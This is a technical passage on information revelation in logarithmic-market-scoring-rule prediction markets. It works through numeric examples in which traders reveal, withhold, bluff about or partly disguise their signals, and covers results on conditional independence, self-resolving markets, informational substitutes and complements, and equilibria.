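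Suppose Alice sets a price *x* inside the range instead of her honest one. Her honest trade can be split into two moves, first to *x* and then to her true belief, both before Bob trades. If she deviates, she makes only the first move, and Bob trades before she moves again. She is in effect choosing whether to trade first or second in a market that opens at *x*, and she does better by trading first. Her loss from deviating is *b* D(*f*||*g*), where *g* is now the chance of Bob's signal for someone whose belief is *x*.

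| Alice's first price with a high 80% signal | Expected loss compared with honest trading, in dollars |
|---|---|
| 0.90 (exaggerating) | 4.44 |
| 0.60 (too cautious) | 3.01 |
| 0.50 (delaying) | 6.63 |
| 0.20 (bluffing) | 27.14 |

Bob treats 0.90 as 0.80, so in that row Alice only loses by moving the price too far. In the other rows she misleads him and profits from correcting him, but that profit is smaller than her loss from setting the misleading price.

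So honest trading is an equilibrium, and Chen and colleagues prove that it is the only one if the signals are informative and distinct. A signal is informative if it is more likely under one outcome than under the other, and so changes the trader's belief. Signals are distinct if no two lead the same trader to the same belief. The result holds whatever Bob believes after an unexpected price.

To see why both conditions matter, suppose that one of Alice's prices leaves Bob unsure which of two signals she has. Because her signals are distinct, the two imply different probabilities of yes. Because Bob's signals are informative, her two signals then imply different probabilities for his signal. Hiding which one she has therefore makes his signal harder to predict, so he earns strictly more than he would if she were honest. The elimination theorem rules out her strategy for this reason. In the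 remaining strategies, each price reveals her signal, and the consistency condition then requires the price to equal her belief.

If Bob's signal were pure noise, Alice would earn the same amount no matter when she revealed hers, so delaying would also be an equilibrium. The requirement that signals be distinct is less restrictive, because two signals that lead to the same belief can be treated as one. The theorem also extends to any finite number of traders who take turns.

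Traders with conditionally independent signals reveal them at once under the logarithmic rule, but not under every scoring rule. Chen and Waggoner give a counterexample with the quadratic rule, in which the event has a prior probability of 0.90 and both signals are right 80% of the time. Alice's signal improves the expected score by 0.030 if she trades before Bob and by 0.038 if she trades after him. One low signal reduces the probability from 0.90 to 0.69, and a second reduces it to 0.36. Under the quadratic rule, this larger second drop makes it worthwhile for Alice to wait. Under the LMSR, which uses the logarithmic rule, the same signals with *b* = 100 would earn her $7.27 before Bob and $5.92 after him. An operator who expects conditionally independent signals therefore has a reason to prefer the logarithmic rule.

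### Markets for outcomes that nobody observes

All these payments depend on the outcome, but some questions never get a definite answer, such as whether a policy caused the change that followed it. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) relied on conditional independence to design a market for such questions.

Traders arrive one at a time, and each trades only once. After every trade, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The operator then uses the last trader's forecast in place of the outcome. If that forecast puts the probability of yes at *r*, each earlier trader receives *r* times their LMSR payoff for yes plus (1 − *r*) times their payoff for no. The exceptions are the last few traders, who are too close to the end for this to work, so the operator pays them a flat fee instead.

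Traders may try to influence the forecast that determines their pay. Suppose Alice moves the price from 0.50 to her true belief of 0.80, and the next trader, Bob, has an 80% signal and turns out to be the last. Alice's expected pay is $19.27. But if Bob thinks she could have a slightly stronger signal, she can report 0.82 and he will believe her. This raises his expected forecast from 0.80 to 0.815 and her expected pay to $21.42. If the real outcome determined her pay, the same exaggeration would lower her expected pay by 13 cents.

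Conditional independence solves this problem if enough traders follow Alice. Each honest price contains all the earlier evidence, so the last trader knows more than anyone before, and each new signal dilutes Alice's contribution. Srinivasan and colleagues derive an upper bound on her influence that shrinks by a constant factor with every further signal. With 80% signals, each one reduces the bound to 0.8 of its previous value. In the example, claiming 0.82 is no longer profitable once twelve such traders come after her. Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that honest trading is an equilibrium if enough of the final traders receive the flat fee. The number needed depends on how informative the signals are and how finely they are graded.

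The random closing time matters because the last trader has so much power over the other traders' pay. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) explains that traders cannot exploit this position if they don't know they hold it.

The design therefore adds to the theory by removing the need for an observed outcome. But everyone trades only once, so it does not deal with a trader who comes back, and the uniqueness result no longer holds. In one equilibrium, everyone repeats the opening price and earns nothing. In another, everyone swaps yes and no, and there is no observed outcome to expose the swap. Honest trading also depends on a common prior, and *Carroll Mechanisms* suggests that it would generally fail without one.

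*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, argues that "self-resolving market" is a misnomer for a method of paying people according to their peers' reports. The review also finds little evidence that paying traders on final prices works. Researchers paid traders this way in one market on whether scientific findings would replicate, after the replications had taken much longer than planned. The market had predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, but its traders had expected the replications to determine their pay. Srinivasan and colleagues themselves call experiments the most important next step.

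## Signals that lead traders to bluff or wait

Independent signals are a natural way to model events that the signals themselves help determine. Chen and colleagues use the example of an election, where each voter privately knows one vote and the votes together decide the winner. Gao and colleagues suggest a jigsaw puzzle, where each trader holds one piece and the market is on what the finished picture shows. In both examples, Alice learns nothing about Bob's vote or piece from her own.

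This is a strict assumption too. Two voters who watched the same debate probably lean the same way, and then their votes aren't independent. Nor can informative signals be both independent and conditionally independent. Chen and colleagues show that if Alice's signal *i* and Bob's signal *j* are conditionally independent, the chance that they occur together exceeds the product of their separate chances by

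Pr(yes) × Pr(no) × [Pr(*i* | yes) − Pr(*i* | no)] × [Pr(*j* | yes) − Pr(*j* | no)].

None of these factors is zero if both signals are informative. For two signals that are each 80% accurate, at even odds, the product for two high signals is 0.09, so both are high 34% of the time instead of the 25% expected if they were independent. The theorem that honest trading is the only equilibrium therefore never applies to independent, informative signals.

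### Two coins

Suppose again that Alice and Bob each see one of two fair coins, and that the market is on whether both land heads. The market opens at the prior of 0.25, with *b* = 100 dollars.

The two coins together determine the outcome, so the traders' total profit is the full entropy of a 25% forecast, which is 0.25 × log₂ 4 + 0.75 × log₂(4/3) = 0.811 bits (56.23 dollars).

If Alice trades honestly, she moves the price to 0.50 when her signal is heads, which leaves one bit of uncertainty, and to 0 when it is tails, which leaves none. On average, 0.5 bits remain, and Bob earns them by removing the remaining uncertainty. Alice earns the other 0.311 bits (21.58 dollars).

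If Alice waits, Bob earns the 0.311 bits and she earns the 0.5 bits (34.66 dollars), which is 13.08 dollars more than she would earn by trading honestly.

One coin alone is worth 0.311 bits, but the two together are worth 0.811, more than twice as much. Whoever trades second collects the difference. Gao and colleagues state that all independent signals have this property when the market opens at the prior. Anunrojwong and colleagues explain that theorists now use the term "informational complements" for a wider class of signals that lead the first trader to withhold everything.

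### If Bob expects honesty

The comparison so far assumes that Bob knows what Alice is doing. If he expects her to be honest, she may do even better by trading as if she had a different signal.

Let Alice's signal be *i*, and suppose she trades as if it were *k*. Write p(*i*) for the probability of yes given *i*, and p(*i*, *j*) for the probability given *i* and Bob's signal *j*. Compared with an honest first trade, setting p(*k*) instead of p(*i*) costs her *b* D(p(*i*)||p(*k*)) on average. Bob believes her and moves the price to p(*k*, *j*). She corrects it to p(*i*, *j*), which earns her *b* D(p(*i*, *j*)||p(*k*, *j*)). Her gain from bluffing is therefore *b* times

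[average over *j* of D(p(*i*, *j*)||p(*k*, *j*))] − D(p(*i*)||p(*k*)).

Because the signals are independent, each of Bob's signals has the same probability whether Alice holds *i* or *k*. So p(*i*) is the average of the probabilities p(*i*, *j*), and p(*k*) is the average of the probabilities p(*k*, *j*), with the same weights. Relative entropy is convex, so the relative entropy between p(*i*) and p(*k*) is at most the average relative entropy between p(*i*, *j*) and p(*k*, *j*). The first term is therefore at least as large as the second, and bluffing never loses money on average.

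To make the gain strictly positive, Chen and colleagues assume general informativeness. For two traders, this means that whatever signal one trader has, different signals of the other lead to different probabilities of yes. They conclude that honest trading is not an equilibrium.

Suppose that whoever announces the result of the coin game gets it wrong one time in ten. The market then pays out on yes with probability 0.90 after two heads and 0.10 otherwise. If Alice trades honestly, she sets the price to 0.50 with heads and 0.10 with tails. If she has tails but sets 0.50, her first trade earns 36.81 dollars less than an honest one. Half the time Bob has heads and moves the price to 0.90, and she earns 175.78 dollars by bringing it back to 0.10. If he has tails, he sets 0.10 and she has nothing to correct. Her second trade therefore earns 87.89 dollars on average, so the bluff gains her 51.08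 dollars. Pretending to have tails when she has heads gains her 36.81 dollars.

With the 70% signals, the same calculation gave 28.73 − 33.89, a loss of 5.16. The chain rule for relative entropy explains the contrast, because it lets us rewrite the gain, again apart from the factor *b*, as

[average over outcomes of D(Bob's signal given *i* and the outcome || Bob's signal given *k* and the outcome)] − D(Bob's signal given *i* || Bob's signal given *k*).

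With conditionally independent signals, the first term is zero because Alice's signal gives no further information about Bob's once the outcome is known, so only the loss remains. With independent signals, the second term is zero and only the gain remains. Alice loses by feigning the wrong 70% signal because Bob's signal will probably match her real one and partly undo the deception. In the coin game, she has no reason to expect Bob's coin to counteract her bluff.

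### Where the coins break the rules

If the announcer never makes mistakes, the gain from bluffing has no limit. When Alice has tails but trades as if she had heads, a trusting Bob with heads moves the price to 1, and the logarithmic rule then pays her an unlimited amount for moving it to 0. The gain is unlimited only because Bob is certain enough to move the price to 1. In the share-based version of the LMSR, no finite purchase can do that.

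The coin game also fails the general informativeness condition, because when Alice has tails, the event can't happen and Bob's coin makes no difference. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this game, but its conclusion still holds, since Alice can profit if Bob trusts her completely. When the announcer can make mistakes, the game still fails the condition, because Bob's coin still makes no difference when Alice has tails, but the bluff still gains 51.08. So the condition is sufficient for a positive gain but not necessary.

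The condition also admits a case it should exclude. In the exclusive-or game, where the event is that the two coins differ, each coin always changes the forecast once the other is known, so the condition holds. But Alice's honest price is 0.50 with either coin, so she has no other honest price to imitate. If Bob ignores any price but 0.50, honest trading is an equilibrium in which nobody reveals anything. The distinguishability condition of Gao and colleagues excludes this game by also requiring each signal to change the forecast on its own.

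### Why waiting leaves Bob the least

If the signals are independent, anything Alice reveals can only help Bob, by the earlier breakdown of his profit. She therefore leaves him the least profit by revealing nothing.

Chen and colleagues reach this result in a way that shows more directly what Alice gains from silence. Suppose she uses two different prices and replaces both with a single price. For each signal Bob might have, his new price is an average of the two he would have set before, and Alice's new price is an average of her two old ones with the same weights. By convexity, the gap between Bob's price and Alice's is on average no larger than before, so his profit can't rise. Alice can repeat this until only one price is left. By the consistency condition, that price must be the prior.

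In the coin example, an honest Alice sets the price at 0 or 0.50. Bob earns nothing after the first price and 69.31 after the second, for an average of 34.66. If Alice instead sets the price at 0.25 in both cases, Bob moves it only to 0.50 when he has heads, because he can't tell whether the right price is 0 or 1. His average profit falls to 21.58.

The argument can give the two averages the same weights because Alice's and Bob's signals are independent. If the signals were related, Alice's price would also change the probability of each of Bob's signals, and merging her prices could make his signal more surprising and so more valuable.

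In general, the informativeness condition ensures that merging prices strictly reduces Bob's profit. The coin game needs a separate check. If Alice's price makes the chance of heads on her coin *q*, the consistent price is *q*/2, and Bob moves it to *q* with heads or 0 with tails. Writing H for the entropy of a forecast, his expected profit in bits is

H(*q*/2) − ½ H(*q*).

This is 0 at *q* = 0, 0.311 at *q* = ½ and 1 at *q* = 1. With natural logarithms, its second derivative is 1/((1 − *q*)(4 − 2*q*)), which is positive for every *q* below 1, so the curve is strictly convex. Since *q* must average ½ over Alice's prices, any information she reveals raises Bob's profit above 0.311 bits.

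### The only possible first trade

Chen and colleagues proved that waiting is best for Alice if Bob knows her strategy, and that honesty is not an equilibrium. They left open whether the three-trade game with independent signals has any equilibrium. Gao and colleagues settled the question in 2013. Their elimination theorem rules out every strategy that earns Alice less than waiting, so waiting is the only candidate for her equilibrium strategy.

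The elimination argument in the coin game depends on Alice earning at least $34.66 on average by waiting, however Bob interprets it. Suppose Bob expects some other strategy, but Alice leaves the price at 0.25. If he has heads, he moves the price to *y*, the chance he gives her of also having heads. If he has tails, he moves it to 0. Alice's expected profit is then 50 ln(1/*y*) dollars if she has heads and 50 ln(1/(1 − *y*)) dollars if she has tails. The average of the two is smallest at *y* = ½, where it is $34.66.

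The equilibrium still needs beliefs for Bob after every other price that give Alice no reason to set that price. Some natural beliefs fail. If Bob took 0.50 as proof that Alice had heads, she would set it when she had tails and profit without limit from his mistake, and if he took it as proof that she had tails, she would set it when she had heads.

Let *y* again be the probability that Bob, when he has heads, assigns to Alice having heads. After a price of 0.50, *y* must fall in a fairly narrow range, from 0.67 to 0.78, to deter Alice from setting that price. If she has heads, she expects to earn 14.38 + 50 ln(1/*y*) by setting 0.50, which is no more than 34.66 if *y* is at least 0.67. If she has tails, she expects to earn −40.55 + 50 ln(1/(1 − *y*)), which is no more than 34.66 if *y* is at most 0.78.

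Gao and colleagues give a general rule for Bob that passes this test at every price. He multiplies the odds in Alice's price by the same factor that his signal alone would apply to the prior odds, as if their signals were conditionally independent. In the coin game, seeing heads would raise his forecast from 0.25 to 0.50, which triples the odds from 1:3 to 1:1. So if Alice sets a price of *x*, Bob triples its odds by setting 3*x*/(1 + 2*x*) if he has heads, and sets 0 if he has tails.

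| Alice's first price | Bob's price if he has heads | Alice's expected profit with either coin, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 32.62 |
| 0.25 (waiting) | 0.50 | 34.66 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 32.62 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 28.77 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 5.27 |

Alice's profit doesn't depend on her coin because of how Bob's rule interacts with the logarithm. Her first price *x* affects her payoff in two places. She collects the score of *x*, and later she pays the score of whatever Bob made of it. If Bob has heads, the difference between these two scores is ln(1 + 2*x*), plus a constant that depends on the outcome but not on *x*. If he has tails, the difference is ln(1 − *x*). Her choice of *x* therefore matters only through Bob's coin, and his coin is equally likely to be heads or tails whatever she has. She maximizes

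½ ln(1 + 2*x*) + ½ ln(1 − *x*),

which peaks at *x* = 0.25, the price that was there already.

The general proof must also cover information structures in which Bob's rule can lead to a price that no belief about Alice's signal would justify. In that case he stops at the most extreme price that one of her signals would justify, and Gao and colleagues show that Alice still loses by moving away from the prior in either direction. Their proof assumes distinguishability, which doesn't hold in the coin example. The calculation above doesn't need it, because Bob's price is always 0 or 3*x*/(1 + 2*x*), so Alice can infer his coin from it when hers is heads, and she already knows the outcome when hers is tails.

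Waiting is therefore an equilibrium, and Alice makes the same first trade in every equilibrium. Bob's beliefs after unexpected prices can vary within limits such as the 0.67 and 0.78 above.

This may worry an operator less than the incentive to bluff did, because in equilibrium neither trader misleads the other and the final price reflects everything either trader knows. But the price reflects none of Alice's information until her last trade. An early forecast will therefore lack her information, and so will the final price if something prevents her from returning.

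### A game in which Alice cannot wait

Bluffing does occur in equilibrium if the rules keep Alice from staying silent. Chen and colleagues had already reported in *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets* that some conditionally dependent signals give traders a reason to bet against their own information. Their 2010 paper works out an example with the two coins, in which Alice's first trade must either be honest or be made as if she had heads.

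Honesty and bluffing differ only when she has tails. If she is honest, she earns 28.77 dollars by moving the price to 0. If she bluffs by setting it to 0.50, she first loses 40.55 dollars. If Bob has tails, he then sets the price to 0 and she earns nothing more. If he has heads, he moves it to *y*, the probability he gives to her having heads, and she earns 100 ln(1/(1 − *y*)) dollars by moving it down to 0.

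Neither option can be her fixed plan. If she never bluffed, Bob would be certain after seeing 0.50, and a bluff would earn her an unlimited amount. If she always bluffed, *y* would be ½, and a bluff would lose her 5.89 on average when honesty would earn 28.77. So she has to randomize, and she is willing to do so only if both options pay the same:

28.77 = −40.55 + 50 ln(1/(1 − *y*)).

The last term must equal 69.31, or 100 ln 2, so 1 − *y* = ¼. Bob's belief after a price of 0.50 is therefore 0.75.

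For that belief to be correct, Alice must have heads three out of every four times she sets a price of 0.50. Heads and tails are equally likely, and she always sets 0.50 when she has heads. When she has tails, she must therefore set 0.50 with probability 1/3 and be truthful with probability 2/3.

With tails, she earns 28.77 either way. With heads, her first trade earns 14.38 on average. Half the time Bob also has heads and stops at 0.75, and she earns 28.77 by moving the price to 1, which adds 14.38 to her average. She therefore expects 28.77, or 0.415 bits, with heads or tails.

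Chen and colleagues solve the game for coins with any probability *p* of heads. After seeing the price that suggests heads, Bob believes Alice has heads with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*p*). When Alice has tails, she bluffs about 76% of the time if *p* is 90%, and about 6% of the time if *p* is 10%. Bluffing is profitable only if Bob has heads, so she bluffs more often when he is more likely to have heads.

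This equilibrium is consistent with the result that Alice always waits, because the two results are about different games. Chen and colleagues do not allow her to leave the price at 0.25. If they did, she could earn at least 34.66 on average by doing so, and bluffing would no longer be an equilibrium.

The bluffing strategy also breaks the consistency condition, which every equilibrium of the unrestricted game satisfies. When Alice sets 0.50, she has heads 75% of the time, and both coins are heads only 37.5% of the time. Bob can therefore move the price from 0.50 to 0.375 without looking at his coin. This earns him 3.16 each time, or 2.11 per game on average, since Alice sets 0.50 in two thirds of games. In the unrestricted game, she could earn that money herself by setting 0.375.

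| Alice's first trade, when Bob knows her strategy | Price with heads | Price with tails | Alice earns, in bits | Bob earns, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50 | 0 | 0.311 | 0.500 |
| Always acts as if she had heads | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.311 | 0.500 |
| Restricted equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.50 one time in three, otherwise 0 | 0.415 | 0.396 |
| The same bluffs at a consistent price | 0.375 | 0.375 one time in three, otherwise 0 | 0.445 | 0.366 |
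| Waits | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.311 |

Once Alice can adjust the price to match her bluffing, she gains by bluffing more often. Each extra bluff makes her price less informative and lowers the consistent price. If she bluffs every time she has tails, Bob learns nothing from her price, the consistent price is 0.25, and bluffing is the same strategy as waiting.

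## Substitutes, complements and revealing only part

The results on immediate revelation and on waiting both concern the logarithmic rule, and each assumes a particular kind of independence. Chen and Waggoner found that both results depend on whether Bob's signal becomes less or more valuable as Alice reveals hers. This property makes sense under any proper scoring rule.

### How much a signal adds

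A signal's value is how much it raises a forecaster's expected score. This equals the average of G at the beliefs the signal can lead to, minus G at the belief before the signal. Two signals are informational substitutes if each is worth less once the other is known, and informational complements if each is worth more.

Under the logarithmic rule, the 80% signals at even odds are substitutes, because each is worth 0.278 bits alone but only 0.182 bits once the other is known. The two coins are complements, because each is worth 0.311 bits alone but 0.5 bits once the other is known.

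The definitions apply to decisions as well as forecasts, because every decision problem has its own convex G, the best expected payoff at each belief. Chen and Waggoner's example is a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the sky are substitutes, because each is worth less to someone who has the other. The temperature and the dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together, which the commuter can't tell from either one alone.

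It isn't enough to compare whole signals, because Alice may reveal only part of hers. The definitions therefore come in weak, moderate and strong versions, which differ in what they let Alice reveal before Bob trades. Suppose her signal is a number from 1 to 6:

- The weak version lets her reveal the number or nothing.
- The moderate version also lets her group the numbers by a fixed rule, for instance by revealing only whether hers is even.
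- The strong version also lets her randomize, for instance by sending the message "even" 90% of the time when her number is even and 20% of the time when it is odd. This covers every signalling scheme.

In each version, the signals are substitutes if Bob's signal is worth least after Alice has revealed everything. They are strict substitutes if his signal is worth strictly more after every other permitted message.

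The mirror-image condition for complements is that Bob's signal is worth least when Alice has revealed nothing, and Anunrojwong and colleagues define strong complements this way. Chen and Waggoner's printed definition requires only that Bob's signal be worth most after full revelation. That isn't quite enough for their theorem on waiting, because Bob's signal could be worth less after some partial message than after silence. Their proof in effect uses the mirror-image condition, and so does the rest of this section.

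In the three-trade game, Alice wants to leave Bob as little profit as possible, so she reveals everything when the signals are strong substitutes and waits when they are strong complements. Chen and Waggoner prove this for any number of traders and any order of trading, provided that the signals are strict substitutes or complements and that traders can infer each other's signals from honest prices. In every equilibrium, traders reveal their signals as early as possible if the signals are strong substitutes, and as late as possible if they are strong complements.

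The converse also holds. If the signals are not strong substitutes, there is an order of trading in which immediate revelation is not an equilibrium. Likewise, if they are not strong complements, there is an order in which waiting is not an equilibrium. The order in the proof is Alice, Bob, Alice.

The result for substitutes is slightly more robust. It holds even under the looser definition of equilibrium that allows empty threats, because a trader can always reveal everything they know and then stop trading, whatever the others threaten to do. The result for complements needs perfect Bayesian equilibrium, because a trader who waits depends on the others to keep trading sensibly.

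Other papers adapt the definition to different problems. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) introduces "rectangle substitutes", which are signals that remain weak substitutes even after each trader's signal is narrowed down to a subset of its possible values. If Alice and Bob hold such signals and nearly agree on a forecast, the forecast is nearly as good as their combined evidence allows. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) defines "projective substitutes" for a setting where experts can withhold their signals but not lie about them. Teams of experts earn money by predicting the final belief of the person consulting them, which gives every expert a reason to reveal their signal if and only if the signals are projective substitutes.

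### The same signals under a different rule

Whether two signals are substitutes depends on the scoring rule as well as on the signals. The same small change of belief is worth a lot where the curve G bends sharply and almost nothing where G is nearly straight.

The two 80% signals at even odds are complements if G is zero between 0.20 and 0.80 and rises with a slope of 1 beyond either end. G has this shape for a manager who acts only when at least 80% sure. One signal alone is worth nothing, because it takes the forecast only to 0.80 or 0.20, where G is still zero. A second signal agrees with the first 68% of the time and then takes the forecast to 0.941 or 0.059, so it is worth 0.68 × 0.141, or 0.096. This scoring rule isn't strictly proper, but giving G a very slight curve everywhere would fix that and leave the comparison much the same.

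Chen and Waggoner give an example of the reverse with independent signals. The event is that at least one of two fair coins lands heads, with prior probability 0.75. G is zero up to 0.75 and rises with a slope of 1 above it. One coin is worth 0.125, because half the time it lands heads and raises the forecast to 1. Both coins together are worth 0.1875, so the second adds only 0.0625. The coins are weak substitutes under this rule, but they are complements under the logarithmic rule, because swapping heads with tails and yes with no turns this game into the earlier one.

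Odd rules like this one are easy to avoid. Independent signals are strong complements under any rule for which averaging two pairs of forecasts gives a pair whose gap is no larger than the average of the two original gaps. The logarithmic and quadratic rules both have this property, so switching to the quadratic rule would not stop Alice from waiting.

When signals are conditionally independent, whether they are substitutes depends more on the scoring rule. In the earlier example with a prior of 0.90, two 80% signals were substitutes under the logarithmic rule, but under the quadratic rule each was worth more after the other. The quadratic G bends equally everywhere, while the logarithmic G bends almost three times as sharply at 0.90 as at 0.50. The first signal moves the forecast away from 0.90, so the sharper bend there raises its value. A second low signal causes a large drop, from 0.69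 to 0.36, but this drop crosses the middle of the curve, where the bend is gentler.

An operator can't always solve the problem by choosing another rule. Chen and Waggoner prove that signals are moderate or strong substitutes under every rule only in the trivial case where any one of them leads to the same forecast as all of them together. But some useful signals are weak complements under every rule. For example, if the event is that two fair coins land on different sides, seeing one coin is worth nothing under any rule, so no rule can make seeing the second coin worth less than seeing the first.

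### Two events at once

Many information structures are neither strong substitutes nor strong complements. Suppose a market forecasts two unrelated events at once by quoting a probability for each of the four combinations of outcomes. One event has even odds, and Alice and Bob each have an 80% signal about it. The other event is that two fair coins both land heads, and each trader sees one coin. Because the events are unrelated, the values from the two earlier examples add up, for a total of 1.272 bits.

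| What Alice reveals in her first trade | Alice earns, in bits | Bob earns, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Her 80% signal and her coin | 0.589 | 0.682 |
| Nothing | 0.682 | 0.589 |
| Only her 80% signal | 0.778 | 0.494 |
| Only her coin | 0.494 | 0.778 |

If Alice had to choose between revealing everything and revealing nothing, she would wait, because the signals taken whole are weak complements. But she does better by trading honestly on one event and waiting on the other, which the moderate version of the definition allows. Chen and Waggoner use a similar pair to separate the weak and moderate versions, a bit that both traders know and an exclusive-or of two coins.

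It remains to show that no other scheme is better, including schemes that mix the two pieces of evidence, such as revealing only whether they point the same way. The proof uses the formula for Bob's profit:

I(B;E|S) = I(B;E) + I(B;S|E) − I(B;S).

Here B stands for Bob's 80% signal and coin together, and E for the outcomes of both events. I(B;E) is fixed at 0.589 bits, and I(B;S|E) cannot be negative. I(B;S) is at most I(B;A), the information that all of Alice's evidence gives about all of Bob's. Alice's coin gives no information about Bob's, and the two events are unrelated, so I(B;A) is just the 0.096 bits that the 80% signals give about each other. Bob therefore earns at least 0.589 − 0.096 bits whatever Alice does, which is 0.494 bits when calculated from the unrounded values.

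If Alice reveals only her 80% signal, Bob earns exactly this minimum. I(B;S) is as large as possible, because she has revealed all her information about his evidence. I(B;S|E) is zero, because the 80% signals are conditionally independent and hers is unrelated to his coin.

If the operator ran a separate market for each event, this would also be an exact equilibrium. Alice's profit would be the sum of her profits in the two markets, and Bob could interpret each price as he does in the equilibrium of that game alone. An outsider would then see one price that already reflects what Alice knows and another that doesn't, and couldn't tell from the prices which was which.

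### Drawing Bob's profit as a curve

In the two-event market, Alice can reveal one piece of evidence and withhold the other. If she has only one signal, which is either high or low, she can reveal part of it only by randomizing. We can read her best scheme off a graph.

Let *q* be the public belief, the probability that Alice's signal is high according to someone who has seen only her message. The graph plots Bob's expected profit against *q* from 0 to 1. Alice can choose which beliefs her messages lead to, but these beliefs must average to the prior probability that her signal is high.

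If Alice uses two messages, they lead to two beliefs, each with a point on the curve. Bob's average profit is the height at the prior of the straight line joining these points, so Alice wants the line to be as low as possible there. The lowest height she can reach is that of the curve's lower convex envelope, the shape of a string pulled tight underneath the curve from one end to the other.

If Alice reveals nothing, the public belief stays at the prior and Bob earns the height of the curve there. If she reveals everything, *q* becomes 0 or 1, and he earns the height of the line between the curve's two ends. So the shape of the curve determines what she should do:

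- If the curve is concave, like a dome, the line between the ends runs below it and she should reveal everything. With the 80% signals, the curve rises from 0.182 bits at either end to 0.278 in the middle.
- If the curve is convex, like a hanging chain, no line between two of its points can pass below it, and she should reveal nothing. In the two-coin game, the curve goes from 0 through 0.311 at the prior to 1.
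- If the curve bends both ways, the string may follow it for part of the way and cut straight across the rest. When the prior lies on a straight stretch that doesn't run all the way from 0 to 1, she should reveal part of her signal.

Under the LMSR, these shapes follow from the entropy version of Bob's profit, which is the uncertainty about his signal after Alice's message minus the uncertainty that would remain if the outcome were also known. Both amounts are concave or linear in *q*. The average uncertainty at two beliefs can't exceed the uncertainty at their average, because knowing which belief applies gives extra information.

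With conditionally independent signals, the amount being subtracted is linear, so Bob's profit is concave. With independent signals, Alice's message carries no information about Bob's signal, so the first amount is constant and his profit is convex. If the signals are neither independent nor conditionally independent, his profit is the difference of two concave functions, which can be concave, convex or neither.

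### Revealing part of a single bit

Kong and Schoenebeck found an information structure in which Alice should reveal only part of a signal with two values. Bob's signal also has two values, and the market uses the logarithmic rule. With the values renamed "high" and "low", the structure is roughly as follows:

| Alice's signal | Bob's signal | How often | Chance of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 32% | 70% |
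| High | Low | 11% | 83% |
| Low | High | 14% | 70% |
| Low | Low | 43% | 9% |

If everyone knows that Alice's signal is high, the chance of yes is 70% or 83%, depending on Bob's signal, so his signal is worth only 0.012 bits. If everyone knows that hers is low, the chance is 70% or 9%, and his signal is worth 0.240 bits. Alice would therefore prefer not to reveal a low signal. But if she always hides her signal, Bob earns 0.153 bits, slightly more than the 0.142 he earns on average when she always reveals it.

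| Public belief that Alice's signal is high | Bob's expected profit, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.240 |
| 0.43 (the prior) | 0.153 |
| 0.81 | 0.021 |
| 0.93 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.012 |

The curve starts at 0.240 and falls slowly at first, then steeply, before levelling out. It touches zero at *q* = 0.93, where the chance of yes is 70% whichever signal Bob has. The tight string leaves the curve at *q* = 0 and meets it again at about *q* = 0.81. At the prior, the string is well below the curve.

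Alice should therefore use one message that leads to a belief of 0 that her signal is high, and another that leads to a belief of 0.81. If her signal is high, she always sets a price of 0.64. If it is low, she sets 0.64 in 18% of cases and otherwise sets her honest price of 0.24. Her honest price with a high signal would be 0.73, but because she sometimes bluffs with a low one, the price consistent with a belief of 0.81 is 0.64.

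| Alice's first trade | Alice earns, in bits | Bob earns, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals her signal | 0.183 | 0.142 |
| Reveals nothing | 0.171 | 0.153 |
| Disguises a low signal 18% of the time | 0.202 | 0.123 |

Each time she disguises a low signal, Bob's expected earnings fall from 0.240 bits to 0.021. But whenever her signal really is high, he earns 0.021 instead of 0.012, a small loss for her. If she disguised low signals more often, the price she sets for both signals would be weaker evidence of which one she has, and Bob's signal would become valuable again.

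These signals are weak substitutes because Alice prefers full revelation to silence. They are also moderate substitutes, since the only fixed ways to group two values are to separate or merge them. But they are not strong substitutes, so the difference between the moderate and strong definitions matters even for a single bit.

The partial disguise earns Alice only slightly more than honest trading, an average of 13.97 dollars compared with 12.67 when *b* = 100 dollars. She would also need to know the joint distribution fairly precisely to find the right scheme. Kong and Schoenebeck tried two other structures with single-bit signals, and Alice did best by revealing everything in one and nothing in the other.

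### Signals that are dependent in both senses

Gao and colleagues had earlier worked out what an equilibrium could look like when the signals are neither independent nor conditionally independent. In a three-trade game where Alice's signal has two values, they found only three candidates for her first trade under their distinguishability condition. She can trade honestly, wait, or always set some price *r* with one signal while mixing between *r* and her honest price with the other. They also mention a strategy that mixes with both signals, but it can be an equilibrium only if honest trading is one too.

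In the mixed strategy, when Alice holds the signal that leads her to randomize, she must expect the same profit from *r* as from her honest price. The partial disguise above has this form, although its information structure violates the distinguishability condition because Alice's signal makes no difference when Bob's is high. It also nearly satisfies the equal-profit condition. With a low signal and *b* = 100, Alice expects $9.81 from the honest price and $9.36 from the disguise. These profits become equal if she disguises a low signal about 17% of the time instead of 18%, which makes Bob slightly more trusting.

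For honest trading, Gao and colleagues give a sufficient condition. Suppose Bob takes every price between Alice's two honest ones at face value. If her expected profit then falls steadily as she moves from her own honest price towards the one for her other signal, honest trading is an equilibrium. They illustrate this with the following probabilities:

| Alice's signal | Bob's signal | Probability of these signals and yes | Probability of these signals and no |
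|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₀ | *b*₀ | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| *a*₁ | *b*₀ | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| *a*₀ | *b*₁ | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| *a*₁ | *b*₁ | 0.05 | 0.05 |

These signals are dependent in both senses, but only slightly. If the event happens, *a*₀ and *b*₀ occur together 33.3% of the time, whereas conditional independence would require 34.6%. If it doesn't happen, the figures are 36.4% and 37.2%. Alice earns 7.75 dollars by trading honestly and 6.38 by waiting. So honest trading can still earn more than waiting when signals depart slightly from conditional independence, which is reassuring because real signals will rarely satisfy that condition exactly. The example is weaker evidence about signals that are strongly related for reasons other than the event.

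Gao and colleagues conjectured that one of their three candidates is always an equilibrium, but they did not prove that every such structure has an equilibrium. The approximate equilibrium of Anunrojwong and colleagues comes close, because Alice plays almost exactly the scheme that leaves Bob the least.

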